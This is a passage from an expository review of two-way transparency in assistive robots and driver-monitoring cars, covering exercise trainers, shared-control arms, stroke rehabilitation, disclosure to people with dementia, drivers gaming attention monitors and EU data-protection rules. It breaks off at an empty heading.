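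## How are the two used in assistance and care?

Unlike a pilot, someone who uses a robot at home may have no training, and she may be frail or have trouble remembering what the machine told her. A car monitors its driver so that she drives safely, while an exercise trainer or rehabilitation robot exists largely to observe its user and respond to her. Her relatives and clinicians may also want to know what the robot learns, such as how far she can lift her arm, and they may find out before she does.

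### An exercise trainer that comments on its user

Gymmy is a humanoid robot with a torso and arms that leads older adults through upper-body exercises. Aharony and colleagues used it to test their transparency-based action model, which ties what the robot discloses to what it does next. Gymmy names each exercise, explains its purpose, demonstrates it and announces the number of repetitions. A depth-sensing camera tracks the user's joints, and the robot counts each correct repetition aloud. The model's three levels add to this:

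| Level | How the robot sets the number of repetitions | What it tells the user in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Low ("what") | At random | Nothing |
| Medium ("why") | From what she told it at the start | The reason for its choice |
| High ("future state") | From her answers and her performance so far | An outline of the whole session and what to expect in it |

In a sample session, the robot began by asking the user for six arm raises. These went well, so it raised the number to eight and told her why. After she fell short in one set, it kept the number at eight and added, "I believe in you!" Halfway through the session, when the number was ten, it asked on a screen whether she wanted more repetitions, fewer or the same. She chose the same, and the robot kept to ten for the remaining exercises. It commented only on her performance, not on states such as fatigue.

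The researchers first tried all three levels on 51 engineering students. The students could not reliably tell them apart, so the researchers dropped the medium level. In a second pilot, ten students rated the high level as more useful than the low one, but no easier to use and no more likeable.

The main experiment involved 21 residents of an independent living facility, aged 75 to 85 and mostly physically active. Each did one session at the low level and one at the high level, in varying order. The researchers left out four people who had not noticed a difference between the levels and two who had technical problems. The table gives the averages for the other 15, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

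| Measure | Low level | High level | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 5.03 | 5.77 | Yes |
| Ease of use | 6.02 | 6.20 | Yes |
| Attitude to the robot | 6.04 | 6.23 | Yes |
| Trust (one part of attitude) | 5.62 | 5.78 | No |
| Intention to use it again | 5.80 | 6.13 | No |
| Share of repetitions completed | 65% | 73% | No |

Aharony and colleagues expected people to be more eager to keep using the more transparent trainer, but most participants wanted to use the robot again whichever version they had just tried.

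The experiment can't show how much of the preference came from being told more. At the low level the robot chose repetition targets at random, so participants were also comparing an arbitrary programme with one fitted to them. The fitting could also explain the higher completion rate. Someone who can manage eight repetitions completes 67% of a random target of 12 and 100% of a target of eight, without doing any more exercise. A third version that adapted the programme without telling participants would separate the two effects. Leaving out the people who noticed no difference probably made the high level look better than it would to a typical group of residents.

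### How much should a home robot disclose about itself?

A robot that carries shopping behind its user is out of her sight, so she relies on sound to know what it is doing. Olatunji, Oron-Gilad and colleagues asked 13 older adults what they wanted to hear from such a robot (*User-Centered Feedback Design in Person-following Robots for Older Adults*, 2021). All of them wanted it to say what it was currently doing, such as "following" or "stopping". Only 38% also wanted to hear its reasons, and 23% its plans.

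In later tests with 12 other people, most preferred a voice to beeps, and most wanted the robot to repeat its status every few seconds. They said this kept them aware of what was happening behind them. In the final test, ten people who heard these messages took 77 seconds on average to fetch an item, while ten who heard nothing took 123 seconds. The researchers read the shorter time as a sign of trust. However, both groups glanced back at the robot about equally often, so the messages don't seem to have replaced checking.

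These users wanted little explanation, while Gymmy's users rated the fuller version more highly. Gymmy's reasons were about the user and affected her next exercise, whereas someone who stops walking can guess why the robot behind her has stopped. How much the robot does on its own may also matter. In *Improving the interaction of Older Adults with Socially Assistive Robots* (Olatunji, Markfeld and colleagues, 2021), 14 older adults set a table with a robotic arm. The impression from watching them was that they wanted more information when the arm worked by itself than when they chose each item. This makes sense, because someone who has just asked for a fork knows why the arm is bringing one.

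Users need information most when the robot works in another room. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) tested whether a second robot could meet this need. Thirty healthy adults asked for water, crisps or fruit, and a wheeled robot with an arm went to fetch it out of their sight. Each person tried two versions. In one, the robot handled failures silently, and the user was told only if the whole task failed. In the other, a humanoid robot called Pepper stayed with the user and reported the fetching robot's progress in speech and on its tablet, using simple states such as "searching", "grasping" and "recovering". If a grasp failed, Pepper told the user and asked whether to try again.

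| Measure | Silent | With Pepper's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of what the system was doing (out of 5) | 3.12 | 4.31 |
| Dependability (out of 5) | 3.36 | 4.18 |
| Share of the time spent attending to the task | 15.8% | 84.6% |
| Time to start the task | 33 s | 50 s |
| Time to fetch the item | 163 s | 137 s |
| Total time | 196 s | 187 s |

Most participants (83%) preferred the version with reports, while 10% preferred the silent one. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the reports added no time overall, since the totals did not differ significantly. But the reports lengthened the start by 16 seconds, and the shorter fetching time may have been due to chance, because the robot happened to need fewer grasps in that version. Zhao and colleagues also counted the jump in attention as a benefit, but spending 85% of the wait attending to the robot's progress could equally be a drawback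 for someone who sent it so that she could rest or read.

Pepper also let users influence what happened after a failure, so the preference may partly reflect having control. Nobody tried the same reports on a phone, so the experiment can't show that a second robot is necessary. Speech also doesn't suit every setting. Kassem and Saad (2023), in *This Was (Not) Intended*, point out that a robot's noises could disturb hospital patients. Lights or projections avoid this, but they help only people who are looking and remember what each signal means.

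### Showing what the machine thinks the user wants

Some people with limited movement operate a robotic arm or a powered wheelchair with a joystick. An arm can move in more ways than a joystick can control at once, so designers add software that infers what the user is reaching for and helps her get there. This is called shared control, and a common version blends two commands:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

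When α is 0 the user has full control, and when it is 1 the robot does. In many systems α rises as the software becomes more confident about the user's goal. Suppose she steers towards a cup on the right at 4 cm per second, but the software has inferred that she wants a bottle on the left and steers that way at the same speed. With α at 0.75, the arm moves left at 2 cm per second. She can see that something is wrong, but she can't tell whether the joystick, the arm or the inference is at fault.

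Showing users the goal a robot has inferred for them is robot-of-human transparency, because it discloses the robot's estimate of their intent. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with 25 people recruited on a university campus. A robot arm gave no information, showed or spoke its best guess of the user's goal, or gave that guess along with its confidence in the alternatives. Any of this feedback made the robot's goal match the user's more often, and people made fewer corrections. Adding the confidence figures did not consistently improve alignment or trust any further.

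The researchers had expected people to prefer the fuller information. On a simple shelving task, 52% preferred the screen that showed every candidate with its confidence, and 24% preferred the screen with one highlighted object. The preference reversed on a cluttered recycling task, where 16% preferred the fuller screen and 48% the simpler one. Few people liked having the percentages read aloud.

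Knowing what a robot thinks they want may not be enough to make people accept its help. In Brooks and Szafir (2020), *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, 27 people wore headsets that could draw virtual images over the real scene. One group saw no virtual images, a second saw a sphere around the object the robot thought they wanted, and a third saw the sphere and the path the arm planned to take. On average, people left 33% of each successful grasp to the robot with no display, 39% with the sphere, and 58% with the sphere and path. Only the last figure was significantly higher than the figure for no display.

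The two experiments are compatible because noticing a wrong guess is different from letting go of the joystick. An arm sometimes has to move away from an object to reach it, which looks like a mistake even to a user who knows that the robot has the right goal. In Lyons's terms, the sphere showed what the robot had concluded about the user and the path showed its own plan, and people relied on the arm more when they had both. Brooks and Szafir did not test the path alone, so the path may have been enough by itself. They also measured how much people relied on the robot, but not whether they stopped when its guess was wrong.

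There is less evidence for wheelchairs. Brooks and Szafir cite work by Zolotas and Demiris in which people drove a shared-control wheelchair better when a headset showed the information behind its planning. The wheelchair helped them avoid obstacles but did not infer where they wanted to go. *CoNav Chair* (2025) reports that shared control was more usable than manual or fully autonomous driving in a tight indoor space. Its 21 participants had no impairment, and the study compared ways of driving, not ways of informing the driver.

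### Does knowing the machine's share reduce the sense of control?

An arm that shares control could also show its user how much of the movement is hers. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, displayed α as a percentage and let 24 people set it with a dial. In a separate test, the researchers chose the level and kept it hidden, and participants could usually tell two levels apart if they differed by 0.2 or more. As the robot's share grew, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control of it, even without a display.

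With the dial, just over half of the trials averaged close to 50% assistance. This may be because the dial started at 50% and many people left it there. In two-thirds of trials, nobody changed it during the movement.

Other experiments suggest that people can know a machine is helping them and still feel in control. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes a study in which a computer helped people point a mouse. The study measured their sense of agency indirectly, using the fact that people tend to judge the delay between an action and its result as shorter when they feel they caused the result. Participants knew about the help, and they kept their sense of agency when the help was mild but lost it at medium and high levels.

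Help can even strengthen people's sense of control. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people steer a dot into a square while a computer ignored their wrong key presses. People felt more in control than when the computer carried out every press, because they did better. According to *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, this kind of gain can persist when people know about the assistance.

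These results look inconsistent with Collier's, where better performance went with less sense of control, but the kind of help may explain the difference. The computer in Wen's study only removed mistakes, while the arm in Collier's study could move in a different direction from the one the user had commanded. A person may accept a large contribution from a machine that carries out her intention and resent a small one that opposes it, so she can learn little from the percentage alone about whether the help suits her.

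Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience control differently from their participants. They cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who needed much less effort when a robotic arm worked autonomously but were on average more satisfied when they operated it themselves.

### Effort and recovery after a stroke

For a stroke patient practising with a robot, effort is part of the treatment. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, describes how patients "slack" when a robot guides them, slowly and automatically reducing their effort as long as the movement stays accurate. Both the patient and her therapist may miss this. Lünenburger, Colombo and Riener (2007), in *Biofeedback for robotic gait rehabilitation*, observed that therapists lose physical contact with the patient when a robot moves her legs, which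 makes it harder to judge what feedback she needs.

A robot that measures forces can estimate who is doing the work. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* defines the amount of assistance as

*a* = |robot's force| / |patient's force + robot's force|

If lifting an arm takes 10 newtons and the patient supplies 6, the robot supplies 4 and *a* is 0.4. If she pushes down with 2 newtons, the robot has to supply 12 and *a* rises to 1.2. A display showing *a* as "the robot's share" would then read 120%, so it would need a separate message for a patient who is resisting.

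In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) measured slacking in 13 people whose left arm was weak after a stroke. The participants followed a moving target while a robotic exoskeleton held up about half the weight of the arm. When they also had to watch for symbols on the screen, the robot came to hold about three-quarters of the weight, so they had halved their own effort. The researchers then added a beep that repeated faster the further the hand was from the target. Effort returned almost to its earlier level, and participants spotted the symbols about as often as before.

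The beep signaled the patients' error but not the robot's share of the work. It worked, but because the robot's help also keeps the error small, a patient can do much less before the beep changes. Displaying the robot's share would show this drop in effort directly. Each exercise lasted two minutes, so the results are evidence of an effect on effort but not on recovery.

The Lokomat, a robot that moves a patient's legs on a treadmill, displays for each step whether the patient is actively moving her hips and knees or the robot has to do it. *Influences of the biofeedback content on robotic post-stroke gait rehabilitation* (Tamburella, Moreno and colleagues, 2019) compared this standard display with one of muscle activity. Ten stroke patients completed six sessions with each. The muscle display did more to reduce spasticity and strengthen muscles, and patients were more motivated with it.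 Patients found the standard display less demanding, and it seemed to make them adapt more to the robot's movements. A patient may thus learn to improve the display's readings, which is useful only if the display measures what she needs to practise. Every patient had a display throughout, so the trial can't show whether either is better than none.

Larger reviews also don't settle whether such information aids recovery. In *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026) pooled nine trials with 272 stroke survivors. The average benefit was 0.43 standard deviations, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.86. To isolate the effect of the robot's physical help, they excluded trials in which the groups received different feedback, the very trials that could show whether giving patients this information matters.

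Telling patients how much the robot helped may also discourage them. In *A comparison of the effects and usability of two exoskeletal robots*, stroke patients who trained without powered assistance described a sense of achievement because they had moved the arm themselves. A severely weak patient who reads that the robot did 80% of the work might lose that feeling. A display could instead show that her own share has risen from 15% to 20% since last week, which is equally accurate and gives her a reason to continue.

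### Dementia and unwelcome conclusions

A stroke patient can often respond to bad news by trying harder, but a person with dementia usually can't reverse the decline a machine has detected. A trainer like Gymmy might record that a woman with dementia completes half as many repetitions as she did in spring and needs most instructions twice. The conclusion that her condition is getting worse may be correct, but hearing it could frighten her. If she forgets the conversation, the same message next week could frighten her again.

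The main argument for telling her is that the conclusion concerns her own life. She may still be able to see a doctor, arrange help or decide who should manage her money. She may also know that the machine is wrong and that the real cause is a sore shoulder or a failing hearing aid. If she later discovers the machine has been reporting on her without telling her, she may refuse to use it.

The closest evidence from users gives this argument limited support. Gymmy's participants rated the version that commented on their performance as more useful. But they lived independently, and the comments were encouraging remarks about a set of arm raises. The older adults who tested the person-following robot were healthy. We can't predict from either study how someone with dementia would react to a robot's statement about her decline.

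The trainer could also use a softer message. Gymmy's script already has some, such as "You almost did it!" after an incomplete set. For the woman with dementia, it could say, "Let's do six today." This is honest and easy to act on, but it is no longer robot-of-human transparency. It is still much better than "You're doing as well as ever", which is false and might encourage her to try something she can no longer do safely.

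The machine could instead inform a carer. Kassem and Saad imagine a robot supporting children in hospital that explains its actions to children and carers in language that suits each, but shows sensitive information only to carers. The scenario is a proposal without data from users, and it does not transfer easily to dementia care, since an adult with dementia has made her own decisions for decades and may still be able to make many of them. A carer can check the machine's estimate, choose a good moment to talk to her and stay to comfort her. But a carer can also act on a mistaken estimate, for example by stopping her from cooking, without her learning why. Whether the carer may lawfully receive the data is a separate question.

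The case for each option depends on what the machine has found. If she looks unsteady, she needs to know at once, and "Please hold the rail, you seem unsteady" gives her the estimate and something to do about it. A judgement about months of decline is less urgent and more likely to be wrong, because a trainer sees only a small part of her life. A clinician or a carer she has chosen could check it first and then tell her in person. She could also decide early in the illness what she wants to hear and who else should hear it. That would not settle every case, since she may say she would rather not know and later ask the robot how she is doing.

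## Where do the two kinds of transparency work against each other?

The two kinds of transparency reach the same person, often through the same screen, and one can undo the benefit of the other. A driver is not watching the road while she reads about her car. If she learns how the car measures her attention, she may find a way to pass its checks while distracted.

### Attention: reading about the car means looking away from the road

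For the official European test of distraction warnings, the European Commission lists points for the test driver to look at. They include the instrument cluster, the infotainment display and the steering-wheel buttons that control it, where these lie in the low zone. Cars usually display information about themselves in these places, so a driver can set off a distraction warning by reading it.

The message "Cruise control will not slow for stopped vehicles at this speed" would have been useful in the Ford crashes. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, its 11 words take nearly 3 seconds to read, and a car at 130 km/h covers 100 metres in that time. A driver could just read it within the 3.5-second limit, but a second sentence would take her past it. Most drivers would split the reading into several glances, which avoids triggering the warning, but they would still look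 away from the road for the same total time.

The distraction warning then adds its own symbol and a sound or vibration. The European rule partly prevents too many messages from appearing at once, because it lets manufacturers suppress distraction warnings while another assistance system is warning of imminent danger. This priority is sensible, but it doesn't cover routine messages about the car.

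A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, avoids the conflict with the monitor. The European test leaves out head-up displays and screens across the base of the windscreen. But a monitor that tracks only gaze cannot distinguish reading the projected text from watching the traffic beyond it, just as Ford's monitor could not distinguish looking at a raised phone from looking at the road. Head-up displays are therefore better suited to a word or two than to an explanation.

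Drivers can listen without taking their eyes off the road, but speech is slow and competes with the warning chimes. A manufacturer could reserve vibration for warnings about the driver and use a voice for news about the car. Drivers would then know, without looking down, whether they or the car needed attention.

The human factors researcher Christopher Miller proposed moving much of the explanation to a quieter time, which he called "displaced transparency". Holder and colleagues take up the idea. People often use automation because they are busy, so they have little attention for an explanation while it is working. In Miller's example, a supervisor plans a reconnaissance mission with an uncrewed vehicle, which will travel for an hour and then search for an hour. If it has found a target by then, it will watch the target for another hour. Otherwise it will leave. Forty-five minutes in, the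 supervisor knows roughly where the vehicle is, why it is there and what it will do next without reading any messages. The vehicle only needs to report departures from the plan. But if it loses contact, it cannot report them, and the supervisor may keep trusting a plan that has failed.

Some evidence supports explaining beforehand. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, found that people's trust in a highly automated car fell for a time after it malfunctioned or asked them to take over. Clear information before the drive prevented this drop. The result concerns trust, so it doesn't show that the informed drivers took over more safely.

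The evidence for explaining afterwards comes mainly from studies of human teams. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 people and found that debriefings improved effectiveness by about 25% on average. A debriefing by a machine might work less well, and any debriefing comes too late to correct a mistake on the trip it covers, so it can only help with later trips.

Lyons had also allowed for information about the robot to come before, during or after an interaction. The timing depends on how long a fact stays true. Ford's limit on stationary vehicles was fixed in the design, so an owner could learn about it before her first drive. A summary of how often she looked away can wait until she has parked, but the car needs to report a blocked camera or a drowsy driver immediately. These urgent messages are easier to notice if the other information comes before or after the drive.

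### Gaming: a driver who knows the measure can satisfy it

A driver who knows that her car estimates her attention from the force on the steering wheel can apply that force even when she is distracted. Drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month did this, and IIHS researchers concluded that they had learned the car's sequence of safeguards.

One response is to keep the measure secret. Under the European rule, manufacturers must list everything they use to measure distraction, but only the bodies that approve the car receive the list. The technical service that tests the car may not pass the list of secondary measures on to the approval authority. The annexes give no reason for this secrecy, and its purpose may be to protect trade secrets as much as to prevent cheating.

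Secrecy gives weak protection, because a driver can work out the measure by noticing what starts and stops the warnings. It also harms drivers who aren't trying to cheat. A driver who hears a chime while checking her mirror cannot tell what, if anything, she did wrong. The case for withholding also differs from the one in Sagheb's game, where the robot and the person had the same goal. A driver who wants to read her messages is working against the monitor.

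A better defence is to measure something that is hard to fake. AAA (2022), the American motoring organisation, compared cameras that watch the driver with monitors that infer her attention from the steering wheel. On average, the cameras led to an alert about 50 seconds sooner, or 1.4 kilometres sooner at 100 km/h. Drivers were engaged for about five times as much of the time with the cameras. But people could get round both kinds of monitor if they tried, so cameras help more with drivers who drift into distraction than with those who set out to deceive the system.

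The wording of the message also matters. The table compares three messages a car could give.

| Message | Easiest way to satisfy it |
|---|---|
| "Turn the wheel slightly" | Turn the wheel and keep reading |
| "Look at the road at least every 5 seconds" | Glance up for a fraction of a second |
| "You have looked away for 14 of the last 30 seconds" | Look at the road for longer |

The last message tells the driver more about the monitor than the first does, but the measure it describes is the hardest to satisfy without watching the road. Telling drivers what is measured makes the monitor easy to game when the measure is a poor substitute for attention. If the measure is good, a driver who tries to improve her score has to do roughly what the designers wanted. Even the measure in the last message can't detect that a driver is looking at a phone if she holds it in her view of the road.

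### Reliance: does a visible monitor invite people to relax?

A driver who sees that the car is monitoring her may assume that it will wake her if she falls asleep or alert her if she gets distracted. The two kinds of transparency then contradict each other. The car's message about itself is that she must keep watching the road, while its "driver attentive" message about her suggests that she is doing well enough.

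It is hard to tell how much of any relaxation comes from the monitor, because partial automation also makes people relax. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) compared manual driving, adaptive cruise control and partial automation over a month. Drivers became more disengaged as they got used to the automation, and the researcher Ian Reagan suggested that some were "getting lulled into a false sense of security". In another study on real roads, drivers drove without automation once a week for comparison. Warnings became more frequent the longer they used the automation, but the drivers showed no significant rise in fatigue or fidgeting.

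Both studies can show an effect of automation, but neither can show whether the monitor made any difference, because neither varied whether drivers could see that it was watching them. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing drivers with and without automation, and with and without a visible monitor. The car would step in equally fast in all four combinations, so making the monitor visible would change only the driver's awareness of it. The table uses invented figures for the share of time drivers spend looking away from the road.

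| | Monitor hidden | Monitor visible |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 10% | 9% |
| Partial automation | 25% | 30% |

In this example, automation alone adds 15 percentage points. The visible monitor makes manual drivers slightly more careful but adds 5 points under automation, where the car seems able to cope. Comparing only the top left and bottom right cells would show a rise of 20 points, but not how much of it came from the monitor.

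The pilots who used the landing planner checked the data less often when the planner explained its advice, so even accurate information can reduce vigilance. But this evidence is indirect, because the information was about the machine's reasoning. A warning that a driver looks tired could easily increase vigilance instead.

Designers can reduce the risk by having the car display the monitor's limits along with its estimate. In a car like Ford's, the message "Camera is checking where you look, not whether you are sleepy" would give a driver less reason to depend on the monitor than "driver attentive". The car can also leave her a task such as light steering, which gives her a reason to look at the road that doesn't depend on a monitor. In Mueller's survey for IIHS, light steering was associated with less interest in hands-free driving.

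### Being watched: the display can change what it measures

Telling a person about her state can change it. A driver who reads that she is drowsy may feel alarmed and be wide awake for a few minutes, so the car's estimate, though right when it was made, is soon wrong. If the car then clears the message, she may conclude that the danger has passed, although she is as short of sleep as before. A workload display could add to the load it reports, since a person who learns that she is overloaded has one more thing to worry about.

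The best evidence is fairly reassuring: feedback about workload did not harm performance in Maior's experiments. But those were laboratory tasks in which nobody's job or safety depended on the workload reading.

Designers can make such a display steadier by separating readings that change quickly from those that change slowly. A car could show that the driver's eyes are open now and also that she has had four long eyelid closures in the past half hour. Sitting up improves only the first reading. Holder and colleagues distinguish information that a system pushes to people from information that people pull from it. A workload estimate that isn't urgent seems a good candidate for pulling, so the person could call it up when she wants it.

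People may also respond by refusing to be monitored, though frequent alerts evidently don't lead most Subaru owners to switch off their driver-monitoring camera. The camera checks for distraction and drowsiness even when the driver is not using partial automation. In an IIHS survey of 3,475 owners, 87% said they drove with the monitor on every time or most times, although 97% had received a distraction alert within 30 days.

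The figures are weaker evidence of whether people would accept a display of their estimated state. Owners had mainly received alerts, and some may have left the monitor on because switching it off was a nuisance. People who dislike cameras may also have bought a different car.

False alarms are probably a bigger threat to acceptance than the camera itself. IIHS notes that glances a driver needs for driving can confuse a monitor, that too many false alarms annoy people, and that annoyance is associated with lower use of other driver assistance. If a monitor wrongly rates a driver as distracted 24 times an hour and shows her every rating, she sees all 24 mistakes and might switch it off. She might keep a silent monitor that makes the same errors, because she never sees them. The remedy is to reduce the errors or to wait for stronger evidence before displaying a rating. Hiding the ratings would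 also avoid annoying her, but she wouldn't know how often the monitor is wrong.

### Disagreement: "I am alert"

When a car rates a driver as drowsy and she replies that she is alert, the two statements are both evidence about her state. How much each should count depends on how often it is wrong. The odds that she is drowsy are

odds = prior odds × (*c* / *f*) × (*d* / *a*)

The prior odds describe how likely the driver was to be drowsy before anyone asked. The detector flags a share *c* of drowsy drivers and wrongly flags a share *f* of alert ones. A share *d* of drowsy drivers would say they were alert, and so would a share *a* of alert drivers. The formula assumes that, given the driver's true state, the detector's errors are unrelated to hers.

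Suppose 5% of drivers are drowsy at a given time. The detector flags 85% of drowsy drivers and 14% of alert ones, close to the rates that the brain-signal program in *SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution* achieved on people it wasn't trained on. Of the alert drivers, 98% say they are alert. The table compares a driver who judges her own alertness poorly, and says she is alert 60% of the time when she is drowsy, with one who judges it well and says so only 10% of the time. These last figures are invented.

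| Situation | Chance she is drowsy after the flag | After a poor judge says "I am alert" | After a good judge says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of drivers drowsy, 14% false flags | 24% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% drowsy, as might be true late at night | 86% | 79% | 38% |
| 5% drowsy, 1% false flags | 82% | 73% | 31% |

In the first row, the driver is probably right even if she is a poor judge, because most drivers are alert. Late at night, or with a much better detector, the same statement from a poor judge should change little. So neither the driver nor the detector should prevail in every disagreement.

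Many people seem to judge themselves poorly when it matters. The San Antonio driver said he had definitely been paying attention, and pilots tend to overestimate how well they perform after waking. The formula's assumption may also fail in a way that makes the driver's word even weaker evidence, because someone who is very drowsy is easier for the detector to catch and perhaps less able to judge herself.

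The car should consider how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely the driver is to be drowsy. If suggesting a rest does 20 times as much good when the driver needs one as it does harm when the driver doesn't, the car should suggest it whenever the chance of drowsiness is above about 5%. By that rule, it should repeat the suggestion to the poor judge in the first row and drop it for the good judge. If an unneeded stop on the motorway does as much harm as a needed one prevents, the car should stop only when the chance is above 50%. At 16%, the driver's denial should therefore be enough to prevent a stop but not a suggestion to rest.

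A car has no initial data on how well its driver judges her own alertness, so it would have to use an average across drivers or learn from her past trips. It can at least accept her statement while still showing her the evidence and leaving the decision to her, as in this message: "You feel alert. The camera has recorded four long eyelid closures since 3:10. Next rest area: 8 km."

She may also have information the car lacks. "I'm squinting into the sun" is more useful than "I am alert", because it explains the reading and the car may be able to check it. Holder and colleagues ask whether systems give people any way to pass on the reason for a disagreement, and want that reason to reach the developers too. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes settling such differences through conversation. Its framework assumes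 that neither the human nor the robot starts with a complete picture of the task, whereas earlier methods usually treated one as the expert and corrected the other. The person can interrupt the robot, or the robot can start a conversation when she does something unexpected. A language model processes what they say, and both can then update their picture of the task.

This framework is for shared tasks and fits driving less well. Conversation takes attention, and a drowsy or distracted driver has little of it. If saying "the sun is in my eyes" always silences the monitor, drivers will learn to say it even when it isn't true. The car could record the explanation and take it into account for a few minutes without clearing the earlier readings.

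The European rule settles the dispute more bluntly by letting a driver switch the warnings off until she next starts the car, whatever the evidence that she is drowsy. A finer control might work better. Holder and colleagues describe a computer-vision project that considered letting users set the balance between missed detections and false ones, for example with a dial. A driver with hooded eyelids could ask for fewer false alarms and accept that the car would miss more real drowsiness. Ideally, she would choose before setting off, while she is still a good judge.

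### Are people and robots too different for this to work?

Frijns and colleagues object that many models of human-robot communication treat the two sides as if they worked in the same way, which the word "bidirectional" also suggests. They propose an asymmetric model that starts from the differences. A robot's camera may cover only part of what a person can see, while an infrared sensor may detect what she can't. People also expect a robot that speaks fluently to understand speech equally well, which it may not. And someone can change a robot directly by reprogramming it, so that what its user learned about it no longer holds.

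They illustrate the problem with a person who teaches a robot a word by pointing to a cup and saying "cup". The robot looks at the cup, stores the label, and turns towards her face two seconds later. Both now connect the object with the word, but she cannot tell whether the robot has just learned the word, already knew it or was even trying to learn it. Between two people, a nod would usually be enough, because each can assume that the other's mind works much like their own.

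Lyons's two kinds of transparency also differ in how certain the machine can be about what it displays. A car can read its own steering mode from memory, but it has to infer drowsiness from the driver's eyelids. If the dashboard shows "Steering assistance: on" and "Driver: alert" in the same lettering, the driver may take both as equally certain. Marking the second as an estimate would be more accurate, even if it looked less tidy.

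Groom and Nass challenged the assumption that robots will succeed as teammates. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so they may prove untrustworthy and human teams may reject them. They suggested that designers consider other ways to organise people and robots.

An earlier experiment with 56 people, reported in *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), found that those who believed they and a computer depended on each other came to feel part of a team with it. The two positions are compatible, because people may feel that a machine is a teammate long before it can do what a good teammate does. This is a reason for caution about a friendly display.

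Defenders of bidirectional transparency reply that not every machine has to be a teammate. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, contrast an autopilot with an autonomous wingman. A pilot can treat the autopilot as a tool because it does a narrow, predictable job. She has to know what the wingman intends and whether it will support her, because she cannot specify in advance everything it should do. On this view, the case for treating a machine as a teammate gets stronger as the machine becomes more autonomous and as it and the person depend more on each other.

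They also cite a survey in which workers described technologies they considered intelligent, and about a third saw theirs as a teammate. Like the 1996 experiment, this shows how people regard machines, not how well the machines perform. A drone simulation that tested performance is more informative. When a synthetic agent replaced one member of a three-person crew, the crew did as well as crews of human novices but worse than a crew with an expert. Crews with the agent also volunteered less information to one another. Good teams share information before anyone asks for it, so the result supports Groom and Nass on one of the most important team skills.

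Lyons and colleagues accept much of this. They note that the most capable learning systems can be the hardest to understand, and that people may have to adapt to the machine too. In a simulated space game, one such system learned to spin its ship as it flew. Its human partners could not make sense of the habit but could still cooperate with the system. Partners may therefore need to predict the behaviour that affects them, but may not need to share the machine's way of thinking.

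Holder and colleagues add that people already judge machines by human standards, for instance by reacting harshly when a vision system labels a flagpole as a person. A user who knew how such a system fails would be less surprised and could watch for the mistake. So the differences that Frijns and colleagues describe are a reason to disclose more, and they themselves recommend that robots communicate their status, their sensing abilities and what they are processing.

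The objection is stronger against a full two-way exchange, in which the machine must also understand what people tell it about themselves. Holder and colleagues concede that researchers have studied this direction much less. Aharony and colleagues call their exercise trainer a milestone for such exchange, but it mostly adjusted the number of repetitions in response to simple answers and counted movements. Lyons's original two kinds of transparency require less, because in both the machine informs people. A driver can use a good estimate of her drowsiness even if she regards the car as only a tool.

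## Who else may see what the machine learns about a person?

A car that tells a driver she looks drowsy gives her a chance to rest, but if it sends the same estimate to her employer, she may lose a shift. Robot-of-human transparency means telling the driver herself. Sharing the estimate with anyone else is a separate decision, and a machine can do either one alone.

| Who receives the estimate | How it could help her | How it could harm her |
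|---|---|---|
| The driver | She stops for a rest | A false alarm annoys her |
| The manufacturer | Engineers fix a detector that misreads her eyes | Staff look at images of her, or the company sells the data |
| Her employer | A dispatcher gives her a longer break | A manager disciplines her |
| Her insurer | She gets a discount | Her premium rises |
| The police | The record shows she was attentive before a crash | The record becomes evidence against her |
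| Her family | Someone else drives her home | Relatives take her keys because of a mistaken estimate |

The driver can often tell when an estimate is wrong because she knows, for example, that she was squinting into the sun. Other people see only the record, where errors that hardly matter to her can add up. Suppose a truck's camera gives one false drowsiness warning every 10 hours. A driver who works 1,920 hours a year gets 192 false warnings and can dismiss each one in a moment. If glasses double the error rate, a colleague who wears them and works the same hours gets 384. A manager who ranks drivers by their number of warnings would conclude that the colleague is twice as sleepy.

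### What the European rule allows to leave the car

Europe requires vehicles to warn drivers who look down for too long. Under Article 6(3) of the regulation on vehicle safety (European Union, 2022), third parties may not have access to data from drowsiness and distraction warning systems "at any time". The systems may not continuously record or keep any data beyond what they need for their purpose, and they must delete the data immediately after processing.

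The European Commission's annexes on distraction warnings add three clauses:

- **No identification.** The system must work without biometric data that identifies anyone in the car. It may still use a camera.
- **Necessary data only.** It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, and it must operate in a "closed loop". The annexes don't define this term, but it normally means that the data stay inside the system.
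- **Data protection law.** Any processing of personal data must also comply with the EU's general rules.

The rule on drowsiness warnings, in a copy published by the Austrian Parliament, has nearly the same clauses.

Together, these provisions strongly favour telling the driver and nobody else. But the NTSB could reconstruct where the San Antonio driver was looking only because Ford's monitor had stored the last five seconds of his gaze. A European system that deletes such data at once would leave investigators without this evidence, and a driver who had been watching the road could not use it to defend herself.

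European cars have a separate crash recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking from shortly before, during and just after a collision. It also stores the state of the car's safety systems, so it might show whether the distraction warning was on. The European Union requires manufacturers to anonymize these data and lets national authorities use them only for accident research and analysis. The recorder must not store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number. The European Commission extended the requirement for a recorder to trucks and buses from 7 January 2026.

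### The objections of July 2026

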